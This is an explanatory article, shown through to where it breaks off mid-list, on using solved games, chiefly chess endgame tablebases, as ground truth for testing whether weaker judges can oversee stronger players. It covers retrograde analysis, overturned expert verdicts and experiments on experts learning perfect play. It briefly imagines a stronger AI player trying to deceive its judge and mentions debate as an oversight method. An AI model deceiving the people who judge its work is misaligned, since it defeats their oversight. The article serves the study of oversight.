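# Solved games as a test of whether weaker judges can oversee superhuman play

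## Solved positions and the problem of judging a stronger player

A game is solved when the result of perfect play is known. Connect Four and checkers are solved. Chess is not, but programmers have solved every position with seven or fewer pieces, including the kings. In those positions, a computer can look up whether a move was right, and the answer does not depend on anyone's skill or opinion.

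AI researchers can use solved positions to study a problem that is hard to study elsewhere. A weaker player, the judge, has to decide whether a stronger player's move was good. The judge cannot find the best move unaided; otherwise there would be little reason to ask the stronger player. People face the same problem when an AI system writes a long program or recommends a treatment that they could not have worked out themselves. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor reliably judge or train a stronger AI system.

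Such a method is hard to test because someone has to know whether the work the judge approved deserved approval, and on most tasks where AI exceeds us, nobody does. Solved positions provide *ground truth*, meaning the correct answer, known independently of the player and the judge. They provide it even for endings like two bishops against a knight, which handbooks called a draw until a computer proved otherwise.

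### Minimax value and value-losing moves

The ground truth about a game position is its *minimax value*: the result (win, draw or loss) when both sides play perfectly from there. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, defines it with a rule that refers back to itself. Count a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, always from the side of the player whose turn it is. Then:

- if the game is over at position p, V(p) is the final score;
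- otherwise, V(p) is the largest value of −V(p·m) over all legal moves m, where p·m is the position after move m.

The minus sign is there because the turn has passed to the opponent, whose gain is the mover's loss.

V(p) is the best value that any move can reach, so every move, however brilliant it looks, either keeps the value of the position or lowers it. A *value-losing move* worsens the minimax value for the player who makes it, by turning a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Many authors call it a blunder or a mistake. A player in a lost position cannot make one, because no result is worse than a loss.

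Value-losing moves can be very common. In Connect Four, two players drop discs into a board of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, Böck (2025) computed the value of every position. With perfect play, the first player wins from the empty board, but only by opening in the centre column. Of the other six opening moves, two lead to a draw and four to a loss, so all six are value-losing.

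### Working backwards from the end

Programmers find minimax values by *retrograde analysis*, which solves a game backwards from its final positions. In a simple game that illustrates the method, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a heap, and whoever takes the last one wins.

A player who faces an empty heap has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last counter. With one or two counters, the player to move can empty the heap, so both are wins. With three, the player must leave one or two, and either is a win for the opponent, so three is a loss. With four, the player can take one and leave the opponent with three, so four is a win. Larger heaps can be worked out in the same way.

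| Counters in the heap | Value for the player to move | Moves that keep the value | Turns left with best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | loss | none, the game is over | 0 |
| 1 | win | take one | 1 |
| 2 | win | take two | 1 |
| 3 | loss | take one or two | 2 |
| 4 | win | take one | 3 |
| 5 | win | take two | 3 |
| 6 | loss | take one or two | 4 |

The computation uses only two rules. A position is a win if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. Applying these rules requires no understanding of the game. The finished table does show a pattern (multiples of three lose), which a person could learn and use instead of the table, but the table would be just as correct without a pattern.

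Anyone with the table can grade any move. With four counters, taking two is a value-losing move because it leaves the opponent with two. With three counters, neither available move is a value-losing move.

Chess needs more care, because it has draws and because pieces can go back to where they came from, so a game may run in circles. Ken Thompson, the Bell Labs programmer who created Unix, dealt with both in the early 1980s when he solved the ending of king and queen against king and rook. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, retells the procedure as Thompson explained it to him in a car park:

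1. List every legal position with those four pieces. There are about 1.9 million.
2. Mark with a 0 each position in which the side with the rook is checkmated.
3. Take back one move from each of these. The side with the queen can mate at once in the positions that result, so mark them 1.
4. Take back another move, and look for positions in which every legal move leads to a position already marked. Mark them 2: the defender loses by force in two half-moves, a half-move being one turn by one player.
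5. Carry on until no new marks appear.

The computation took half a day on a mainframe and assigned numbers to over 1.7 million positions. The highest number was 61, counting both players' turns, so the longest win takes 31 moves.

The positions that remain unmarked are draws. An unmarked position has no move to a position that is lost for the opponent, or the procedure would have marked it as a win. Unless it is a stalemate, which is a draw under the rules, it also has at least one move to another unmarked position, or the procedure would have marked it as a loss. Either player can therefore keep moving to unmarked positions, so neither can force mate. Thompson's version marked only the wins for the queen, so his unmarked tenth also included a few positions that the side with the rook wins. A complete solution works backwards from both sides' checkmates before treating the remaining positions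 as draws.

Later programs do the bookkeeping more cleverly. In *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris*, Gévay and Danner (2014) give each unsettled position a counter that starts at its number of legal moves. When their program marks a position as lost for the player to move, it marks every position one move earlier as won. When it marks a position as won, it subtracts one from the counter of every position one move earlier. If a counter reaches zero, that position is lost, because every move from it leads to a win for the opponent. The program processes positions in order of their distance from the end of the game, so it also calculates those distances correctly. Any positions still unsettled when it finishes are draws.

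Captures and promotions determine the order in which chess tables must be built. A capture in an eight-piece position leads to a seven-piece position, so the seven-piece tables must exist first. A pawn that promotes becomes a queen, rook, bishop or knight, so endings without pawns must be solved before endings with one pawn, those before endings with two, and so on. *Op1* (2026), from the free chess site Lichess, reports that solving one eight-piece ending, with a rook and three pawns against a rook and a pawn, requires tables for 175 other eight-piece endings. If pawns could promote only to queens, 8 would be enough, but some positions would get the wrong value because sometimes the only good move is to promote to a lesser piece.

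### What a chess tablebase stores

A *tablebase* is a table of the minimax value of every position with at most a given number of pieces. Most tablebases also store a distance for each win and loss, so that a program can choose winning moves that reduce it. Gévay and Danner point out that without these distances, a program can move from one won position to another forever without getting any closer to the end.

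The most obvious number for a table to store is *distance to mate*, the number of moves to checkmate when the winner plays fastest and the loser resists longest. Some tables store the distance to *conversion* instead, which is the number of moves until mate or until a capture or promotion that keeps the win. The two can differ by many moves. In the chess.com blog post *Eight-piece tablebases*, Rocky64 mentions a seven-piece position that is 517 moves from conversion and 545 from mate.

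Wins of that length run into the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. If a player follows distance to mate, the opponent may be able to claim a draw before the mate arrives. The popular Syzygy tables therefore store the distance to the next capture or pawn move that keeps the win, because either event resets the count. According to Lichess, this is the only one of the three measures that reliably avoids such a draw wherever that is possible. However, the resulting play looks odd to people, with pawns pushed forward at the first opportunity.

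The value of a chess position depends on which rules are in force. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) describes a 584-move win from the newest tables that exists only if the players ignore the fifty-move rule. Takizawa's definition covers this because it includes in a position any counters that the rules require. The same pieces on the same squares can therefore be two positions with different values, depending on whether the players have made five or forty-five moves in a row without a capture or pawn move.

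A game between Boris Gelfand and Peter Svidler at the 2001 world championship shows how much the fifty-move rule can matter to a grader. Svidler reached queen against rook with a forced mate in 22. ChessBase's *Perfect endgame play* (2015) gives the distance to mate after each move. Svidler's distance fell to 18, rose to 21 when he missed a fork that would have won the rook, and then fluctuated. Some fifty moves later the game was drawn under the fifty-move rule, with a forced mate in 14 still on the board. Every move Svidler made in that stretch kept a theoretical win, so a table that ignores the rule would show no errors. A table that accounts for the rule would show at least one value-losing move, because Svidler began with a win and finished with a draw. Researchers who grade moves therefore have to say which kind of table they used.

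### How far to trust the table

Tablebases come from complicated programs that run for days or weeks, so one may ask why they should count as ground truth.

A table is easy to check against itself. Every entry must agree with the entries one move later, according to the two rules above. If the table also records distances, agreement everywhere proves it correct. The wins in one follow from the mates, the wins in three follow from the wins in one, and so on. A false win would have to rest on another false win with a smaller distance, and the distances cannot keep decreasing forever.

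Comparing results from independent programs is another safeguard. Ronald de Man, who designed the Syzygy tables, announced a new program for eight-piece tables in May 2026, posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*. One of his first results was the ending of four knights against two rooks, and its statistics matched those the endgame researcher Marc Bourzutschky had obtained earlier with different software. Readers on the forum noticed that de Man's longest win started with two knights giving check at once, which no legal game can produce. He replied that he had knowingly kept such positions because removing them would stop his counts from matching other people's. Böck made a similar comparison for Connect Four, where the counts of positions agreed with John Tromp's and the values agreed with an earlier partial solution.

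Hardware faults remain possible. Takizawa (2023) acknowledges this in *Othello is Solved*, whose computation ran across several supercomputers, and relies on error-correcting memory and on public code that lets others repeat any part of the work. An error in a much-used table is still far less likely than an error by the person or program under test, which is enough for the test to work.

### Solved from the start, or solved everywhere

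People use the word "solved" for several different achievements, and the difference decides whether a game is any use for testing judges.

An *ultra-weak* solution, the least informative kind, proves the result of the starting position without providing a way to play. For example, mathematicians can prove with a short argument that the first player wins at Hex, but the argument contains no moves. A *weak* solution adds a strategy that achieves the result from the starting position. A *strong* solution gives the value of every position that legal play can reach.

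To grade an arbitrary move, a researcher needs the value of the position before and after it. A strong solution always provides both values. A weak solution provides them only for the positions its strategy needed, and a game between two ordinary players will reach other positions within a few moves.

Othello illustrates how little a weak solution guarantees. Takizawa proved in 2023 that perfect play on the standard board ends in a draw. The game has about 10^28 positions. By selecting which ones to examine, Takizawa needed to solve only about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, though this still meant searching about 10^18 positions in all. The resulting program never loses. But if the opponent blunders into a lost position, the program is not guaranteed to win. It may make moves that turn the win into a draw, and the proof would still hold.

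In the 2024 paper, Takizawa proposed a middle way, the *semi-strong* solution. It covers every position that can arise as long as at least one player makes no mistakes, with a fixed choice among equally good moves. For Connect Four, it is about 9,000 times smaller than the strong solution. It could be used to grade a person playing against the perfect program, because it contains the value of every reply the person could make. In a game between two people, however, the position may be missing once both have erred, so grading any move by any player requires a strong solution.

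Here is where the main games stand.

Every position in Connect Four has been solved. James Allen and Victor Allis each solved the game from the starting position in 1988, fifteen days apart. Tromp's 1995 database of positions after eight half-moves let a computer solve any later position in seconds. Böck built a table covering all 4,531,985,219,092 positions, which takes up 89.6 gigabytes and took one processor core 47 hours to build.

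**Awari**, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, has also been solved for every position. Romein and Bal (2002), in *Awari is Solved*, ran retrograde analysis over all 889,063,398,406 positions on a computer with 144 processors. With perfect play, the game is a draw.

Checkers is solved from the starting position. In *Checkers is solved*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2007) proved that the game is a draw and gave an explicit strategy that never loses, after a computation that had run almost continuously since 1989. They examined only a fraction of the possible games, but their proof includes a full tablebase of every position with up to ten pieces, 39 trillion in all according to IEEE Spectrum's *checkers solved*. A researcher can grade any move from a position in that database, but usually cannot do so for other positions.

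**Othello**, as above, is solved from the starting position only.

**Chess** has not been solved from the starting position, even in the ultra-weak sense, but its endings with up to seven pieces are solved as thoroughly as Connect Four. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* (2018), revoof announced that Bojun Guo and de Man had finished free tables for all these positions, of which about 4.2 × 10^14 legal ones have exactly seven pieces. No move adds a piece, so play that begins in the tables stays in them. For grading moves, chess with up to seven pieces is therefore a separate, strongly solved game. Hundreds of millions of recorded games reach these positions, and many very strong programs play them. This is why most of the evidence about judging stronger players comes from chess endings and rather little from awari.

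### Eight pieces

There are about 3.8 × 10^16 legal chess positions with eight pieces, nearly a hundred times as many as with seven. As of late 2026, the tables for eight-piece positions are incomplete.

The largest part is the set that Bourzutschky computed and that Lichess put online in February 2026 under the name op1. It covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file, so that each stands in the other's way. Neither can promote unless something gets captured first. This restriction makes the computation tractable. A capture leads to a seven-piece position, which is solved already, and any move without a capture leaves the facing pawns in place and so stays inside the set. There is no need to solve the rest of eight-piece chess first. (Lichess leaves out very lopsided cases in which one side has nothing but a pawn.)

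Op1 holds about 5 × 10^14 positions and fills 63 tebibytes. It covers only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in real games, presumably because the game starts with eight such pairs of pawns and one of them usually survives. The tables have already settled some famous arguments. Analysts took about thirty years to establish convincingly that a particular bishop move on move 66 was the only way to draw the ninth game of the 1984 match between Karpov and Kasparov, which the tables confirm in one lookup.

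Lichess describes a full set of eight-piece tables as not on the horizon. De Man's new program could in principle produce them on ordinary hardware with a lot of disk space. It took under six hours on the four-knights ending, but that table is small because identical pieces reduce a table's size, and some of the others would be 48 times larger. There are 2,520 tables to make. De Man estimates that the finished set will take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes and does not expect it before the end of 2030. After the first two tables, he sounded more optimistic about the computing time and thought the real obstacle was finding somebody willing to host that much data.

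### The basic test

Given a strong solution, an experiment on oversight needs a position whose value the researcher can look up, a move or recommendation by a strong player, a judge who cannot consult the solution, and a score that compares the judge's verdict with the solution.

For example, a researcher picks a seven-piece position that is won for White. A strong engine (a chess program that estimates positions and searches ahead, but can be wrong) chooses a move. A club player sees the position and the move, perhaps with some time to analyse, and judges whether the move keeps the win. The researcher then looks up the correct answer.

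Nearly every part of the test can vary. The judge may be a grandmaster, a beginner, a weak program or an engine, and the strong player may be a person. The judge may see only the move, see an explanation with it, or hear two strong systems argue for opposite answers, which is the oversight method that researchers call debate. The strong player may be trying to help or to deceive. In every version, the judge is scored against the game's known solution, so a judge fooled by the stronger player cannot score well.

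Accuracy alone is a misleading way to score judges, because strong players rarely make mistakes. Even Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine far above human level, makes value-losing moves in solved endings, but only rarely. Suppose a strong player makes 1,000 moves, of which 20 are value-losing. A judge who approves every move is right 98% of the time. A judge who catches 15 of the 20 errors but wrongly objects to 50 good moves is right only 94.5% of the time. The first judge is more accurate but useless as a supervisor. Evaluators therefore need either to count caught errors and rejected good moves separately, or to build a test set in which good and bad moves are equally common. The balanced test set is cleaner, but it no longer resembles the work of supervising a player who seldom errs.

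Test positions also have to include many in which the obvious guess is wrong. De Man's other early table covers six knights against a bare king. Its results are so predictable from the material that the win-draw-loss part compresses to 46 megabytes, while the distances need 1.6 gigabytes. A judge who has learned only to count pieces would get nearly all of these positions right.

It also matters whether the judge has to say if a move keeps the position's value or say what that value is, because even a strong engine can get one right and the other wrong. As Plaat (2020) explains in *Learning to Play*, classical engines combine a search function that looks ahead with an evaluation function that assigns a number to each position it reaches. That number is an estimate and may differ from the minimax value. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* describes an eight-piece position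 in which Black has exactly one winning move. A strong engine with six-piece tables found the move after a minute on a modern laptop, but rated Black's position as only slightly better. Someone who used that rating to judge whether Black was winning would probably have concluded that the position was a draw.

### What the table cannot grade

The minimax value has three settings, and a good deal of what players mean by a good move falls between them.

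A solution table is least useful for judging drawn positions, because it doesn't show which side is easier to play. In many draws, one side is a single mistake away from losing while the other can be careless, and any strong human would much rather have the second side. Gévay and Danner noticed the effect in Nine Men's Morris, a board game in which players form rows of three. A program that relies on the strong solution alone keeps drifting into drawn positions that are difficult for it to play, and ends up drawing even with novices. Thompson had seen the same thing in chess, where his program would sometimes give away its extra material in a drawn position because this didn't change the result.

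Gévay and Danner extended retrograde analysis from three outcomes to many so that their program could sort draws into better and worse ones. Against fallible opponents, it then had a better chance of winning than a program that picked at random among the perfect moves. But their ranking of draws is a heuristic about which positions are likely to cause an opponent trouble, and it is less authoritative than the solved values of win, draw and loss. A researcher who graded a judge against it would be comparing the judge's opinion with another opinion, though a well-informed one.

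Won positions have a milder form of the problem. Distance to mate distinguishes between winning moves, but it assumes perfect resistance and measures the length of a win, not its difficulty. A mate in 30 by a routine that every club player knows may be a much better practical choice than a mate in 12 that requires finding the only winning move several times in a row. If a judge prefers the slower win, the table cannot show that the judge is mistaken. The test is even weaker in lost positions, where every legal move passes, including one that allows mate next turn when another would have set the opponent a problem that few people could solve.

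The table also doesn't show why a move is good. If an engine recommends the right move but gives a false explanation, or a judge approves a good move because of a misunderstanding, the lookup still records a success.

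## Expert verdicts that tablebases overturned

Chess players wrote down verdicts on endings for more than a thousand years before tablebases made it possible to check which were correct. Players rely on textbook verdicts that one side wins, or that the other can draw, when they decide which pieces to exchange. Most of these verdicts were right. The best-known exception concerns an ending with only five pieces.

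### Two bishops against a knight

In *Chess Studies* (1851), Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz gave a position in which a king and two bishops face a king and a knight. There are no pawns, so the side with the bishops must either give mate or win the knight. It must also keep both bishops, because a king and one bishop cannot force mate. Kling and Horwitz thought that the bishops win in most cases, but not if the defender gets the knight to a square diagonally next to a corner, such as b7, with the king beside it. From b7 the knight guards c5 and d6, where the attacker wants to bring the king, and the defender's king guards the knight.

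The book printed no analysis in support. Even so, according to EG's *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983), every authority since 1851 had agreed with the verdict. (EG is a magazine about composed endings.)

The verdict that the bishops won most positions and the knight had only one refuge was easy to accept, because it sounded like the result of careful study. Anyone who tried to break the set-up would probably have moved the bishops around for twenty moves, made no visible progress and stopped, with no easy way to tell whether they had missed a win or there was none to find.

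John Roycroft, EG's editor, weakened the verdict in 1972 by showing that the bishops can drive the defender out of the corner. The position is therefore not a fortress, a set-up that the stronger side can never break. Roycroft left open whether the defender could rebuild the set-up in another corner, but added that it looked as if the defender could.

In 1983 Ken Thompson wrote to Roycroft to ask which five-piece ending he should solve, and Roycroft had no doubt that it should be two bishops against a knight. The computation showed that the bishops win from the Kling and Horwitz position and in general, apart from exceptional positions where the defender draws quickly. The longest win takes 66 moves. EG cautioned that the maximum might be 67, but *Chess Endgame Records* (Haworth, 2013), which draws on later tables by several programmers, gives 66.

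Roycroft compared ten of the computer's solutions from the hardest starting positions and picked out five phases:

1. The attacking king spends 11 or 12 moves freeing its bishops, which start out jammed in a corner.
2. After another 14 or 15 moves, the defender reaches the Kling and Horwitz set-up.
3. The bishops force the defender out, by a manoeuvre similar to the one Roycroft had published in 1972.
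4. For some 23 moves the defender tries to rebuild the set-up elsewhere and fails each time, ending up at the edge of the board.
5. In the last dozen moves or so, the defender loses the knight.

The fourth phase settled the question that Roycroft had left open. None of that phase was in any book, and Roycroft found parts of it excruciatingly slow and mysterious. He advised readers not to trust computers blindly in unexplored territory, but the demonstration convinced him. He later set out to master the ending himself.

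### Wins that were too long for the rules

Under the fifty-move rule, the defender could claim a draw before a 66-move win without a capture was complete, and EG suggested that the ending now qualified for an exception. The international chess federation, FIDE, agreed and in the late 1980s allowed 75 moves for two bishops against a knight and a handful of other endings.

Seventy-five moves were enough for the bishops to win, but researchers kept finding longer wins as tablebases grew. By 1991, Lewis Stiller had found a 243-move win with rook and knight against two knights. A rule that accommodated every such win would have needed constant revision, and some games would have lasted days. In 1992 FIDE abolished the exceptions and restored the fifty-move limit for every ending.

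Because of the fifty-move rule, some theoretically won positions with two bishops against a knight are draws in a tournament. Judged by a table that accounts for the rule, the old authorities would be wrong about fewer positions than they were by Thompson's table. They would still be wrong about the ending in general, because many of the wins take fewer than fifty moves.

### Other verdicts on whole endings

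*Rook versus Bishop* (Müller and Haworth, 2013) describes several more reversals, including one in which experts had overrated the attacker's chances rather than underrated them. Players had assumed that, with queens on the board, two extra pawns on the g- and h-files would win. The English grandmaster John Nunn pointed out in 2005 that the defender usually draws if the king is well placed.

Another case is rook against bishop when each side also has a pawn on the a-file, White's on a2 and Black's on a3. The French analyst André Chéron studied this ending in 1948, and his work implied that White should always win. In the tables, White wins 81% of positions with White to move, but only 39% with Black to move. These percentages count every possible placement of the pieces, including many where the player to move can capture something immediately, so they are a poor guide to what happens in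 games. The ending arose in a 1979 game between Jan Timman and Dragoljub Velimirović, and the position was a draw until Velimirović put his king on the wrong square on move 68.

The most striking reversal in the article concerns a position from a 1989 game between Sergei Tiviakov and Korsunsky, with rook and two pawns against bishop and two pawns. The accepted view was that Black had a fortress, and Karsten Müller, a German grandmaster who co-wrote the article, had said so in print many times. In 2012 Jonathan Hawkins pointed out that White wins.

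One winning method is to exchange a pair of pawns, which is surprising because exchanging pawns normally helps the defender, who then has fewer to worry about. Here it leads to a six-piece ending that White wins, though mate can take 73 moves. Tiviakov had won the 1989 game by bringing his king in. Müller still called the position a fortress in 2007, so that win had evidently not changed the verdict.

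### Right results with faulty proofs

An expert can also give the right result for a position but support it with moves that don't work. The best place to find such errors is the *endgame study*, a composed position in which White has to win or draw and should have essentially only one way to do it. The composer publishes the solution with the position, so a computer can check the moves as well as the result.

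Two published chess studies stated the correct result but gave solutions that fail. In Vasily Dolgov's 1988 study, White's queen manoeuvres for 36 moves and finally captures a knight, supposedly winning. Black can then give up the rook, and if the queen takes it, Black has no legal move and the game is a draw by stalemate. White could have won easily with a different check on move 34. In S. Kolikhmatov's study, which won first prize in a 1986 tournament, White was supposed to draw by moving the queen back and forth, but Black can answer with a forced mate. A quiet king move would have drawn.

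Van der Heijden, Bleicher and Haworth searched for such errors in bulk by checking a large database of studies against six-piece tables. They looked at every position in the composer's main line that had six or fewer pieces, and flagged a study if any of those positions had the wrong value. They reported the draws in *Endgame Table Testing of Studies* and the wins in their 2010 sequel, *Endgame table testing of studies*.

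| | White should draw | White should win |
|---|---|---|
| Studies checked | 15,387 | 24,669 |
| Studies with a wrong value in the main line | 1,503 | 1,479 |
| Copying errors in the database | 154 | 163 |
| Faulty studies | 1,349 (8.8%) | 1,316 (5.3%) |
| Faults that nobody had reported before | 545 | 662 |

The counts of faulty studies combine those with wrong results and those with right results but faulty proofs. V. Villani's 1947 study claims a win for White that does not exist. Near the end, Villani has a black pawn promote to a knight, after which White wins, but Black can draw by promoting to a queen, rook or bishop instead. G. Petenyi's 1908 study makes a larger error, claiming a win for White in a position that Black wins.

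About one in ten of the flagged studies contained a copying error, which may not have been the composer's. The tables also leave out castling, so sound studies that depend on it would have looked faulty, and the researchers had to check those by hand to avoid wrongly blaming the composers.

In practical endings, too, the verdict can be right and the usual explanation wrong. In a 2011 game, Vasyl Ivanchuk, playing Black, defended with a bishop against Boris Gelfand's rook in a position that Müller and Haworth confirm is a draw. Black can't hold it just by keeping the bishop on the long diagonal and waiting, though that is the natural explanation for the draw. At two points in their analysis, the only way to draw is to leave that diagonal, so a player who trusted the explanation would have lost. Ivanchuk found the move when he needed it.

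### Wins that nobody could describe

Experts can look up every move of the longest wins and still be unable to say what the winner is trying to do. Haworth calls these lines the hardest to explain in chess terms.

The longest known wins grow quickly with the number of pieces. The figures below are from Haworth's list as of August 2014, converted from half-moves and ignoring the fifty-move rule.

| Pieces | Most moves to conversion | Most moves to mate |
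|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 28 |
| 4 | 33 | 43 |
| 5 | 114 | 127 |
| 6 | 243 | 262 |
| 7 | 517 | 549 |

The longest distance to mate with six pieces occurs in rook and knight against two knights, and with seven pieces in queen and pawn against rook, bishop and knight. Before that seven-piece record was found, *New endgame record* (2005) announced a win of 290 moves, which Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval had found in one of the few seven-piece endings solved by then. Bourzutschky expected deeper wins to turn up.

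Haworth fitted a line to the distances to mate and got the rule of thumb that three more pieces make the longest mate about ten times as long. By this rule, there is an even chance that the longest eight-piece mate takes 1,200 moves or more. The 584-move win in the newest eight-piece tables is well short of that, but those tables cover only a small part of the positions.

Positions with very long forced mates hardly ever occur in games. *Data-mining chess databases* (Bleicher, Haworth and van der Heijden, 2010) examined about 4.2 million positions with six or fewer pieces from recorded games and found only 75 that were more than 150 moves from mate. The longest mate was in a 2007 game between two leading grandmasters, Sergey Karjakin and Alexei Shirov. Shirov had a forced mate in 209 moves with rook and bishop against two knights, but the game ended in a draw.

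It would be harsh to call that result an error of judgement, and the fifty-move rule may have prevented the win anyway. But it means that an expert's failure to see a win is weak evidence of a draw in endings where wins run to hundreds of moves, though much stronger evidence where wins are short.

### How often the experts were right

These cases are unusual. Müller and Haworth write that the verdict on a major cornerstone position is very seldom overturned, and that endgame theory is fairly stable compared with opening theory. They know the field well, but this is their impression, and they don't give a count.

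Using a later and larger edition of the database, Bleicher and colleagues tested 45,392 endgame studies and found faults in 3,068, or 6.8%. The true share must be somewhat higher, because the test could not detect mistakes made while more than six pieces were on the board or in variations outside the main line. However, composers look for positions in which the obvious move fails, so they can be expected to make more mistakes than textbook authors do with standard endings.

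Quality also varied widely between publications. Van der Heijden and colleagues mention a 2006 book in which 153 of 176 studies seem to be incorrect. In a recent tournament for composers, a single analyst, Mario García, refuted 8 of the 22 studies the judges had honoured.

Players also did well. Bleicher and colleagues found that 266,236 of roughly 4.5 million recorded games reached a position with six or fewer pieces, and that in 87.5% of these, neither player then made a move that worsened the result they could force. That figure somewhat overstates the players' skill, since many of the games were already decided and needed only routine moves. In the same games, players missed 1,914 mates in one.

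Timman's win against Velimirović is a better example of what experts can do in a hard ending. After the mistake on move 68, Timman was 36 moves from conversion, and Velimirović could have claimed a draw on move 114 if there had been no capture or pawn move by then. Over the next 35 moves, neither player's errors changed the distance to conversion by more than nine moves. Velimirović resigned on move 103. The grandmaster Ulf Andersson helped Timman during adjournments, and they had improved on Chéron's published analysis. No tablebase for the ending existed at the time.

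### Why agreement was weak evidence

By 1980, the authorities had agreed for well over a century about whether a knight could hold out against two bishops. Their agreement was much weaker evidence than it would have seemed to an outsider, because it went back to one position that Kling and Horwitz had printed without analysis.

Agreement among experts is much weaker evidence when most of them are repeating one analysis than when each has worked independently. Suppose that an expert who analyses the ending properly has an 80% chance of getting it right. If ten experts work independently, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If one does the analysis and the other nine repeat the result, the chance is one in five, although an outsider still sees ten experts in agreement.

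Writers can also keep copying an error after someone has corrected it. In 1981 Timman correctly worked out where Black's king is safe in the ending from the Velimirović game. The first six-piece table, computed in 1987, covered exactly that ending, and its few errors were in rare positions that did not affect the game. Yet Mark Dvoretsky's *Endgame Manual*, published in 2003, still held that White should always win. Many sources also give the wrong square for the king move that lost the game.

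Independent work would have helped, but less than the calculation above suggests. The calculation assumes that one analyst's mistake makes another's no more likely, but analysts who never read one another can still get stuck at the same place if the position is hard for all of them for the same reason. Roycroft did his own analysis in 1972 and found something that nobody had published. When he reached the part of the win that is slow and hard to follow, his guess agreed with the old verdict.

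Chess engines search further than people do, but they can also miss a win that takes dozens of moves to show visible progress. According to Müller and Haworth, the engines of 2013 could not find the long win in the Tiviakov position without tablebases. If Müller had checked his verdict with an engine in 2007, he would probably have got the same result.

The studies give a rough idea of how much ordinary checking catches. Composers, tournament judges, editors and solvers had all had the chance to find the faults, in later years with the help of engines. They had already caught 1,458 of the 2,665 faulty studies in the table above, or 55%. The rest had stayed in the collection as sound work, in some cases for more than eighty years. Checking also produced false alarms. Van der Heijden and colleagues note that later programs had restored some studies whose apparent refutations were wrong.

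## Experts who tried to learn perfect play

A tablebase can show an expert that a verdict was wrong, but the expert may not judge the next position any better without it. Whether they improve matters for oversight because a judge who has to look up every answer adds nothing to what the tablebase already provides.

Researchers mostly asked experts to play well or to explain good play, not to grade someone else's moves. Playing is a slightly different skill from judging, because a player needs to find only one good move per turn, while a judge has to assess whatever move is played. The two skills still overlap a good deal, since both depend on knowing which positions are won.

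### Queen against rook

Strong players used to think that queen against rook was an easy win. Friedel recalls inviting some of them to prove it against Ken Thompson's endgame table and watching them fail repeatedly. The best-known player to fail was the American grandmaster Walter Browne, who played the side with the queen in 1978 against Belle, Thompson's chess computer.

According to *Browne v Belle*, a chess.com post by DavidMMIX, the first game stopped after 45 moves, when Browne conceded a draw under the fifty-move rule. Perfect play wins this ending in at most 31 moves, so Browne had started with at least 19 spare moves and had used them all.

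Browne then studied the ending and won a rematch, though his play was still far from perfect. By the usual account, he captured the rook on the fiftieth move, the last one that counted. DavidMMIX singles out the last 16 moves, in which Browne repeatedly used *zugzwang*, a situation where a player would be safe if they could pass, but any move they make hurts their position.

Accounts disagree about the date of Browne's failure. Friedel places it at a tournament in New Jersey in the early 1980s, soon after Thompson finished the table. However, Chessprogramming wiki's *Thompson's Databases* lists a January 1979 *Minnesota Chess Journal* article on queen against rook, and links it to Browne, Belle and a 1978 computer chess event. That supports 1978 for the match and means Thompson had the table by then, several years earlier than Friedel remembers. Friedel may be thinking of a later exhibition.

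A draw and a win are a crude measure of what Browne learned, because a few wasted moves near the limit could account for the difference. *Reference Fallible Endgame Play* (2003) proposes a finer measure and tries it on these two games. It defines a range of imaginary players, from random to perfect. All of them are at least as likely to choose a better move as a worse one, and the more skilled they are, the more they favour the better moves. A researcher can then estimate which imaginary player a real one most resembles, using every move of a game instead of only its result.

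### Roycroft against the two bishops

John Roycroft, the editor of EG, set out to learn a much harder ending under test conditions. He was an expert in endings and a strong player, though not a master. Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett reported in 1980 that, in an earlier test, he had played won positions with a rook against a knight without error, judged against a complete table.

For the new project, Roycroft wanted an ending too complex for a specialist to master unaided. He chose two bishops against a knight, an ending with about 250 million positions, for which Thompson's table had just overturned the accepted verdict.

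In *Expert Against Oracle*, Roycroft (1988) describes a two-part design. In the first part, which began in October 1984, he studied the ending with any aid he liked except the table, though he could use 12 lines of play already taken from it. He then played against the table. In the second part, he had unlimited access to the table before his performance was measured again. For any legal position, he could look up every best move and the number of moves that remained with best play.

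This is close to an ideal experiment on whether the truth helps an expert, although it had only one subject.

*Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reports that Roycroft achieved at least partial mastery of the ending but could not master all of it. He had previously played perfectly with rook against knight, so the difficulty of this ending seems a better explanation than a lack of talent or diligence.

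Roycroft's own description of the win, which he divided into five phases, shows that he got stuck on the fourth. In the third phase, a player can aim for one of only four known positions in which the bishops drive the king out of its fortress without letting it rebuild the fortress in any corner. Roycroft had no such target for the long fourth phase. He called it "complex, fluid, lengthy and difficult" and noted that the defender often seems on the verge of success. That warning is accurate, but a player cannot use it to choose a move.

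Roycroft could look up the best moves in the table as often as he liked, but he had to work out for himself what they had in common.

### One winning line and three explanations

Michie and Hayes-Michie next tried queen against two bishops, an ending they expected to be even less accessible. According to Roycroft, this was the second ending in which a computer had upset the specialist literature. The longest win takes 71 moves.

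Roycroft wrote to 13 masters, analysts and endgame specialists, including the grandmasters Pal Benko, John Nunn, Jon Speelman and Jan Timman. He enclosed a 71-move win with best play by both sides and asked them to describe its main features, perhaps as phases. As a model, he added his own five-phase account of the two bishops against the knight.

Three people replied, and all asked to remain anonymous. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the problem's complexity had awed those who didn't reply, though some may just have been busy.

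The replies disagree about almost everything that a learner would want to know:

- The first found no special phases at all. It listed some recurring features, such as sudden long-distance moves by the queen, and said that the queen did the work more or less alone while White's king was not very active.
- The second divided the win at moves 5, 24 and 60. It treated the march of White's king to the centre as essential.
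- The third divided it into stretches of 10, 33 and 28 moves: freeing the king, squeezing the defenders from both sides, then driving them into a corner. It compared the queen to a sheepdog and the king to the man who watches.

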